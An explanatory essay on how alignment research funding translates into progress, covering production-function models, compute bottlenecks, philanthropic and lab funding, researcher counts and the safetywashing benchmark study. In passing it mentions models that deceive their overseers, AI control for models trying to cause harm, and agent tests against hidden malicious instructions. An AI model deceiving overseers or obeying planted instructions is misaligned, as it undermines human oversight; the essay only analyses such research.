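# Does money turn into alignment progress? Evidence on the research production function

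## What is a research production function?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers design training methods that reward the intended behaviour, test whether models deceive the people who oversee them, and look for ways to supervise systems whose work humans can no longer easily check. They work at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models), universities, nonprofits and government institutes. "AI safety" is a broader category. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, counts alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation as AI safety.

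A research production function describes how the output of research depends on its inputs. Economists took the idea from manufacturing, where a production function gives the number of cars a plant can make with a given number of workers and machines. The inputs to alignment work, like those to other research, include researchers, time, knowledge from earlier research, and compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Nobody has estimated a production function for alignment, but writing one down is still worthwhile, even with guessed numbers, because it shows which guesses the answer depends on.

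### Three links between money and progress

Money buys inputs, inputs produce research output, and that output leads to progress on the problem. Any one of these links can be weak even when the other two are strong.

Doubling spending on a small field may not double its research input, because the funder is bidding mostly for people who already work in it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in US wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, since the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Most research spending goes to salaries, so much of the new money bought the same labour at a higher price, and the usual estimates of what such policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. However, a study of rich countries' industries and French firms, whose abstract appears in The National Interest's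 *Note to Trump*, found that when government research money drew in private research money, the private money paid for real hiring as well as higher wages. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, warn that the next researcher a field hires may be less productive than the average one already there, in which case even a correct headcount overstates the new input.

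A production function, in the strict sense, is the relationship between inputs and output. Output here means experiments, papers, training methods, software tools and negative results.

The link from research output to progress is less clear in alignment than in most fields, because researchers disagree about what the problem is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals of alignment: AI systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, AI systems whose use does not worsen harmful social trends, and future, very powerful AI systems that do not pursue ends of their own against human interests. A method that reduces a model's false statements is clear progress towards the first ideal, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone concerned about AI takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent.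 The same papers can therefore count as a lot of progress, a little, or on some views a step backwards, depending on the ideal, even if progress towards each ideal could be measured perfectly.

### Elasticity and the next dollar

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. If the elasticity of output with respect to staff is 0.5, adding one percent more staff raises output by about 0.5 percent, and doubling staff multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

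Policy models already use numbers of this kind. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the main scenario, the pace of capability research has an elasticity of one half to compute. Halving capability research's share of compute therefore cuts its pace to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what it was. If the elasticity is lower, a regulator who moves compute from capability research to safety research causes less delay, which makes capability research look like a better source of compute. The scenario assumes the value of one half, so the conclusion depends on whether that value is right.

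An elasticity below one implies diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. People often confuse the average return, which is a field's total output divided by its total input, with the marginal return, which is what the next researcher or dollar adds. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 useful results a year and the elasticity is 0.5. The average return is one result per researcher, but the 101st researcher adds only about half a result. With 400 researchers, the field produces 200 results, the average return falls to a half, and the marginal return falls to a quarter. As long as the elasticity stays constant, the marginal return equals the elasticity times the average return. In this example, a funder who used the field's average return to predict the return on the next grant would overestimate it by a factor of two.

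"What the next dollar adds" can mean two things. In *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (1979), the economist Zvi Griliches separated the effect of one more dollar with all other investment held constant from its total effect, which includes any other investment the dollar brings about. A grant that persuades a frontier lab to lend a university its compute may have a large total effect but only a slight effect with other investment held constant.

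Diminishing returns also appear between output and progress when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefit of work on such problems should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years of work, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 100 to 200 person-years raises the chance of a solution by 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as much additional work. The model is not specific to alignment, though it is fair to say that nobody knows how hard alignment is.

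### The formulas

Growth economists have a standard equation for the production of ideas, which Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out in several equivalent forms. With a constant added to fix the scale, it reads:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing knowledge. The constant θ (theta) converts the rest of the formula into units of ideas, and it is high in fields where research is productive whatever the values of R and A.

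The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the number of researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas. If λ is below 1, there is a duplication effect, in which people working in parallel repeat or obstruct one another's work, and the loss grows with their number.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means each discovery makes researchers more productive, as a better microscope does, while a negative φ means new discoveries get harder because the easy ones have already been made. When φ is between 0 and 1, more knowledge raises the yearly flow of ideas but lowers the percentage growth of knowledge. At φ = 0.5, for example, doubling the stock of knowledge raises the flow by 41 percent, but percentage growth falls by 29 percent because the stock is twice as large. Economists who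 care about percentage growth therefore often write β = 1 − φ and describe a positive β as ideas getting harder to find. Estimates of β differ widely between settings (Jones gives about 3 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips), and no one has estimated it for alignment.

The equation has only one current input, and alignment research needs at least two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, deal with this by putting a combined research effort F where Jones has R. F depends on K, the compute available for experiments, and L, the labour of researchers. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form:

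F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, and 1 − γ is its elasticity with respect to labour. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Under this form, a lab can always make up for a shortage of compute by adding researchers, although it may need a great many.

That is a strong assumption, and the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, relaxes it:

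F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This version adds σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, each of little use without the other, if it is below 1. When σ is 1 the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas, and when it is 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The weight on compute is γ, and ρ (rho) is just a convenient way of writing σ.

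When inputs are complements, a scarce one can become a bottleneck, meaning that it limits output even when the others are plentiful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit for AI research if compute stays fixed, compute and labour have equal weight, and labour grows without end. At σ = 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast as it did at the start. The ceiling is four times the starting speed at 0.67 and 32 times at 0.83, and there is no ceiling at 1. The ceiling is therefore extremely sensitive to σ in the range where σ is hard to estimate. Forethought also cautions about borrowing σ from studies of factories, because those studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula over thousandfold changes.

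Compute is only one candidate for the scarce input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute and data as possible limits on AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the CES form to the tasks that make up research, with σ below 1, so even if an AI does most of those tasks superbly, output is still limited by the ones only people can do. The bottleneck in alignment research is disputed. Some plans to automate the field assume that the scarce input is the ability of the AI models, which would mean that alignment research speeds up as models improve. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, rejects that assumption and looks for the barriers in the structure of the work.

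### A doubled budget

Suppose the budget for alignment salaries doubles and competition for staff raises pay by 30 percent. The field can then employ 2/1.3 = 1.54 times as many staff. If the elasticity of research output with respect to staff is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.54^0.5 = 1.24, or 24 percent. If pay had stayed the same, output would have risen by 41 percent.

In this example, the elasticity of staff with respect to money is 0.62 and the elasticity of output with respect to staff is 0.5. Multiplying them gives an elasticity of output with respect to money of 0.31. If that figure stayed constant, the marginal dollar would buy about 31 percent as much output as the average dollar spent so far.

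Now suppose compute is fixed and researchers cannot easily do without it (σ is below 1). With equal weights on compute and labour and λ set to 1, the elasticity of output to staff starts at 0.5, as before, but it shrinks as staff numbers grow because more people share the same machines.

| Change in staff, with compute fixed | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 percent more | output up 24% | up 21% | up 14% |
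| Ten times as many | up 216% | up 82% | up 19% |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | up 100% at most | up 19% at most |

When compute is very hard to replace, doubling the budget raises output by 14 percent instead of 24, and the field has already achieved most of the gains possible from hiring alone. If compute had grown by 54 percent along with staff, output would also have risen by 54 percent under all three assumptions. A funder in the situation shown in the right-hand column should therefore spend on compute.

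The last link runs from research output to the chance of solving the problem. If output is the effective effort on a problem of unknown difficulty, we can assume that each doubling of it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution. Doubling the money raises output by 24 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, so it adds about 3 points, or 2 with the tight bottleneck. All these numbers are invented, but with other numbers too, modest losses at each link would compound into a large loss by the end.

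### The trouble with spending data

The obvious way to replace invented numbers with real ones is to plot each year's spending on alignment against that year's papers and read off the slope. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar calculation, which they call the naive method, that divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. If spending grows by 40 percent a year and papers by 20 percent, the estimate is 0.5. They accept the method for rough estimates where both series grow steadily. But even when it works, it gives only the ratio λ/β for the idea equation, which combines the loss from too many people working at once with the loss from easy results running out. A funder would want to separate the two, because slower hiring helps only with the loss from too many people working at once.

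A worse problem is that the causation may run the other way, because funders put money into fields that look promising. If a new technique made alignment experiments easy, the number of papers doubled, and donors responded by doubling their grants, the plot would show an elasticity of 1 even if the grants had no effect. Griliches described this problem in industrial research, where firms set research budgets partly by past sales and profits. He warned that an apparent effect of research on output could be mostly the effect of output on research.

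The delay between spending and output also distorts measured yield. A grant pays for a hire next year and a paper the year after. If every $100,000 produced exactly one paper two years later, and spending doubled each year, then dividing this year's papers by this year's spending would understate the true yield by a factor of four. If spending then stopped growing, papers would keep rising for two more years, which might look like an increase in efficiency.

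Outside events can also affect both spending and output. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of a government that raises research spending as a stimulus whenever there is a recession. Productivity changes in a recession for many other reasons, and in the plot all of those changes look like effects of the research. In alignment, the equivalent event is the release of a strikingly capable model, which can bring in donors and give researchers something new to study in the same month.

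More elaborate statistics can't make up for sparse data. Solving for the parameters of the idea equation takes at least four dated measurements of the knowledge stock, even if the data contain no noise, and alignment researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Erdil and colleagues report that even in better-documented fields, often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference (λ = 0). That result probably reflects the limits of the data rather than the true effect of research. Whitfill and Wu had a similar problem with 27 yearly observations of four AI companies. When they used compute itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible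 in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other at all. They also list reverse causation as a reason for caution.

A natural experiment would help, meaning a change in funding that happened for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. Clancy gives the example of the space race. Rivalry with the Soviet Union, not the state of the US economy, drove a huge expansion of American research on space technology, so later changes in productivity are better evidence of what the research achieved. In alignment, a large donor might go bankrupt through bad investments. A funder might also score proposals and fund those above a cutoff, so that projects just above and just below it differ little except in funding, or choose by lottery among proposals with nearly equal scores. The outcomes of the unfunded projects then serve as an estimate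 of what would have happened to the funded ones without the money.

To separate the links, someone would also have to record pay, headcount and compute alongside the papers for several years. Even then, a well-run natural experiment could measure the return on the next few million dollars quite well but leave the return on a vastly larger programme almost as uncertain as before. In the table above, 54 percent more staff raises output by 24 percent in one case and 21 percent in another, a difference too small to detect in the noise of any real field. With ten times the staff, output in the same two cases differs by more than a factor of two.

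## How much money and how many people go into alignment research?

Philanthropic grants are the best-documented input to alignment research, and the largest published totals come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

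Some of this growth comes from changes in how the funder works. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. It also encourages existing grantees to ask for more, including money for compute and higher salaries. The near-tripling of commitments therefore doesn't mean the field has nearly three times as many projects worth funding.

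Commitments may also be spent over several years. Coefficient Giving describes two recent grants, one of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and one of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together they add about $138 million to the commitments, but if the two organisations spend the money evenly, they will spend only about $58 million of it a year. As a rough illustration, if grantees spent half of each commitment in the year they received it and half in the next, total spending would be about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. Spending would still grow by a factor of 2.6, but the total committed in 2026 would overstate that year's spending by almost half.

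The totals also cover more than alignment. By definition they include security and fieldbuilding, and technical AI safety includes work that does not change a model's goals, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Coefficient Giving does not give a separate figure for alignment.

### The largest grants

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does theoretical and rigorous experimental work on alignment. According to Resolution's announcement, $108 million of that is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Almost a third of the largest grant in the field may therefore never reach Resolution. The announcement gives no end date, so we can't convert the grant into a yearly budget.

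Resolution will regrant a small part of the base to alignment researchers elsewhere and to infrastructure that the field shares, so adding up the budgets of alignment organisations would count that money twice. The rest will pay for staff and compute, including AI models that do part of the research. Resolution says its pay is well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it will not match the equity that frontier labs offer. How much the grant adds to the field's labour depends on whom it attracts. Hiring a mathematician who has never worked on alignment adds a researcher to the field, but drawing one from another alignment nonprofit with better pay does so only if that nonprofit finds a replacement.

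Redwood Research is an older nonprofit known for its work on AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had already received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The new grant of over $70 million is about twice as large, but Smith does not say how long the earlier grant was meant to last. If it covered a single year, Redwood's yearly funding has hardly changed.

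Alignment research also has funders other than Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments secured during 2025 by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022. The funders include Coefficient Giving, the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the think tank CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the frontier labs' industry body. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The same money will also pay for a technical governance team, fellowships for at least 20 people a year and a third annual workshop. Some of the $30 million is presumably also included in Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025, so the two figures should not be added together.

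### Governments, the OpenAI Foundation and the labs

Government money for alignment is hard to separate from private money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, set up the Alignment Project, a fund that gives independent researchers grants of up to £1 million. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the fund, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. OpenAI says the grant supports approaches that complement its own alignment research. The money comes from a frontier lab but a government body chooses the projects, so it could be counted under either. The institute also does its own research, so the fund is only part of what Britain contributes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes in several countries have had trouble keeping staff. If so, their budgets may overstate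 how much research they produce.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more wealth than any other funder in this area but has only begun to spend it. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 percent of the stake's value. Giving has since sped up, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months and several hundred million paid out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing.

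Most of that billion probably has nothing to do with alignment. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divides the foundation's planned spending among disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. The resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when its head, Wojciech Zaremba, described it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. Alignment falls under model safety, along with independent testing and public systems for checking that models are safe in use. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, but Zaremba does not say how the money is divided.

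The biggest unknown is how much the frontier labs themselves spend on alignment. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. These estimates rest on press reports of company projections, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative, and they don't list safety separately. If alignment research received 1 percent of Anthropic's research compute, that would be worth $41 million. A 10 percent share would be worth $410 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2025. A lab would also struggle to separate its alignment spending from its other spending, because training a model to follow instructions reliably is both alignment work and product development.

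### The expected wave of donations

In the same September 2026 interview with Smith, Berger said that new AI wealth could bring American philanthropy roughly $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covered every charitable cause, and it assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public and that donors would spend about 10 percent of their assets a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that it was a modelled projection and that nobody had committed the money.

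The model comes from the May 2026 blog post *The third wave of American philanthropy* by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated the new charitable assets at $370 billion. Spending 10 percent of that each year would come to $37 billion. About $90 billion of the assets would come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, assuming they own 13 percent of a company worth $900 billion. Anthropic's employees would add roughly $60 billion. The 10 percent rate lies between the 5 to 9 percent that foundations typically pay out each year and the 20 to 25 percent typical of donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. Ransohoff noted that the companies could do badly, their stock market listings could be delayed, or the donors could be more cautious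 than expected.

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first of the two listings on which Berger's figure depended. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. That is only a quarter more than Ransohoff's figure, although the company is worth two-thirds more than in the model. Since the pledge covers 80 percent of the founders' holdings, it implies that they own about $140 billion of the company, or 9 percent, compared with 13 percent in the model.

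Little of this money can reach grantees yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. But *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. The fund may therefore add almost nothing to alignment budgets.

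How much the wave of donations matters for alignment depends on what share goes to alignment, which nobody knows. One percent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, roughly the size of Coefficient Giving's AI safety portfolio in 2025. Five percent would be $2 billion, about twice the portfolio expected for 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had essentially no idea how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are individuals.

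Stan also points out that independent scrutiny of frontier AI now depends on the market value of the companies that build it. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give just as labs had less to spend on their own alignment teams. A crash would also make a poor natural experiment, because grants and the labs' own alignment work would shrink together.

### Counting the researchers

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An earlier post by the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical for 2022. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years, growing 26 percent a year. A curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025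 gives 21 percent a year.

The author listed 67 active organisations with technical staff and guessed each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The count covers technical safety research in general, including interpretability, robustness and work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), so the number of people working on alignment alone must be lower. At the large labs it includes only teams that work on safety full time, and it may well miss people there. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, against 30 in the data. Another noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising with each revision, which suggested that the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200. The author had other explanations for part of that pattern, including a change of model.

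The growth rates are less certain than the totals. The fitted curve assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early numbers and understates growth. The comparison of 2022 with 2025 overstates growth, because part of the doubling comes from the later post including organisations that the earlier one missed. Growth of 20 to 30 percent a year seems a reasonable estimate, but the data aren't good enough to confirm it. Another commenter estimated that capability research is growing at 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller fraction of AI researchers even as their number rises.

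The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at the big labs and in universities. This is much larger than the count of 600 because it covers more kinds of work and includes people whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations. A study of returns could count people either way, but it would have to count them the same way every year.

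### Spending per researcher

Funding per person shows a striking trend. The 2025 headcount in the table comes from the LessWrong post, and the other two are extrapolated backwards and forwards from it, assuming growth of 21 percent a year.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Technical safety researchers | Commitments per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about 500 | $340,000 |
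| 2025 | $351 million | about 600 | $580,000 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | about 730 | $1.4 million |

Dividing these commitments by the headcount does not give the cost of a researcher. The commitments cover several years, pay for security work and training as well as research, and leave out every other funder. The headcount includes lab employees whom Coefficient Giving does not pay. Some of these errors raise the ratio and others lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

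The trend is more reliable than the level, because most of the errors affect every year. Even if the number of researchers grew by 50 percent in 2026, commitments per researcher would still almost double. The extra money could go to higher pay, more compute, support staff, or training for newcomers, or it could sit unspent at organisations that have not yet hired. Only some of these raise research output soon, and higher pay for people already in the field may not raise it at all. The totals don't show how the money is divided among these.

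The ratio is also useful for checking plans. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, including compute and support. Resolution's base grant would pay for 108 researcher-years. That is enough to employ 36 people for three years, or about 6 percent of the 2025 headcount. A billion dollars would pay for 1,000 researcher-years, more than all the researchers counted in the field could supply in 2026, even if none of them worked for a lab.

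Spending per researcher doesn't measure the return on the money, because it doesn't include research output. A rise from $580,000 to $1.4 million could mean that funders are bidding against one another for the same few hundred people. It could equally mean that researchers who used to wait for machines now have enough of them, in which case each researcher may be producing more than before.

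## Can alignment progress be measured?

Alignment progress has no agreed unit, so estimates of the return on funding have to rely on proxies. The usual ones are papers and citations, the share of a lab's publications on safety, benchmark scores, the methods that labs adopt in their products, and expert judgment. These measures often conflict, and several can rise for reasons unrelated to progress.

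### Papers and citations

Papers are the easiest output to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, uses a machine learning model to identify AI safety articles in a database of academic publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research, with growth of 312 percent over the period. ETO defines safety very broadly, including security and related concerns, and warns that the model sometimes picks out the wrong articles.

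The latest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The previous edition gave the American share as 30 percent, or about 13,500 articles. The American count fell by about 1,700 even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024, a much bigger year for the field. The drop almost certainly comes from a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes more accurate records of where authors work and an expanded classification of research fields. Comparing funding with article counts across the two editions would mostly measure that revision.

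The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a narrower count. It used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 9 papers as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, although one of the three conferences had yet to take place that year. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent.

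A plot of money against papers can easily mislead. From 2024 to 2025, safety papers at the conferences rose from 370 to 744 and Coefficient Giving's commitments also roughly doubled, which gives a naive elasticity of about one. But of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be obtained, only 150 had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated field, and few grants made in 2025 could have produced a conference paper the same year.

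Counting conference papers also misses much of the work that safety money pays for, because much safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers were about AI control, the speciality of Redwood Research, which has received some of the field's largest grants.

Citations are some evidence that other researchers found a paper useful. In ETO's earlier data, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But citations per paper tend to rise as a field grows, because there are more papers to cite each one. Citations also take time to accumulate. Indian safety articles average 13 citations and American ones 48, but India's output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, so most of its articles are recent.

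A lab's publications might at least show its priorities. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used an AI model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that the analysis missed a separate blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another objected that labs publish little of the research that improves their frontier models. If a lab ran 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects but published 50 of each, safety would make up 50 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects.

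### The safetywashing study

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. They seem to measure progress more directly than a count of papers because they test the models themselves. But a more capable model may do better on a safety benchmark even if nobody has done any safety research.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They used the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, choosing the weights that captured as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.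 A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, and −100 percent means it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
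| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists harmful requests with an automatically generated suffix | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows are capability benchmarks too. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely related to capability or training compute.

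Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. This need not be deliberate. People tend to label work by well-known safety researchers as safety research automatically, and companies like to appear responsible. Researchers also have an incentive to describe capability work as safety to win grants. More safety funding could therefore increase the number of safety papers without changing the research being done.

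A better-designed metric can remove much of the problem. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model is right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent. Root mean squared calibration error measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1 percent.

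A high correlation does not show that capability caused the safety score, because the labs that build the most capable models may also do the most alignment training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing 27 base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation with capability was still 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 percent for MT-Bench, so alignment training can explain only part of the pattern. The method also cannot detect improvements that help every model equally. If a new technique raised all 26 models' truthfulness by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation.

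Later studies support the warning, with qualifications. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while safety benchmarks with the same label do not. According to the study, this may just mean that safety has many separate parts. Even so, a funder's choice among benchmarks for the same property may change which models appear to have improved.

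*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. As capability rose, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data tended to rise, while scores on a test of harmful tasks tended to fall. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests in a small group of models disappeared when the group grew to 18. The study found no good evidence of a single underlying safety factor, so averaging such tests into a safety index would be hard to justify.

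High scores are also weak evidence of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical bound still allows a true failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The bound also assumes that real use resembles the tests, and attackers will look for cases that differ from them.

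### Progress net of capability

One way to deal with safetywashing is to count only the improvement that capability doesn't explain:

net progress = change in safety score − change expected from greater capability

Suppose models typically gain 2 points on a safety test for each unit of capability. If a new model is 5 units more capable and scores 13 points higher, capability accounts for 10 of those points, and the net progress is 3. Ren and colleagues describe a similar idea, differential progress, which improves safety disproportionately.

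The expected change is hard to estimate. If earlier models improved partly because of alignment research, the trend already includes some of its benefits, and subtracting the trend removes them. It would be fairer to train two copies of the same model, one with the new method and one without, and measure both safety and capability. Some experiments instead report the fraction of a gap that a method closes, such as performance gap recovered or safety gap closed. Ren and colleagues warn that rules such as holding the model constant have been weak in the past because later researchers ignore them.

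Some evidence suggests that net progress is possible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, found that extra training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. A safety programme can be worth paying for even if gains in general capability also improve the same scores.

### Does alignment research make AI more powerful?

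A capability spillover is the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more powerful. The disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains one model to predict their choices, then trains a chatbot to give answers that this model rates highly. The chatbot follows instructions better and is less likely to produce things people object to. It is also a better product, which can attract customers and investment.

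Critics say that people prefer competent answers, so training on their preferences partly trains competence. Ren and colleagues take the high correlation between MT-Bench scores and capability as evidence that preference alignment, as researchers usually measure it, is hardly distinct from capability. They also found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on that benchmark. Defenders distinguish what a system can do from how well people can direct it towards a goal, and worry that its abilities might carry over to new situations when its intended goals do not. Ren and colleagues dismiss such verbal distinctions. However, their result is about the benchmarks, and it doesn't show whether human feedback makes models easier to direct in ways that those benchmarks miss.

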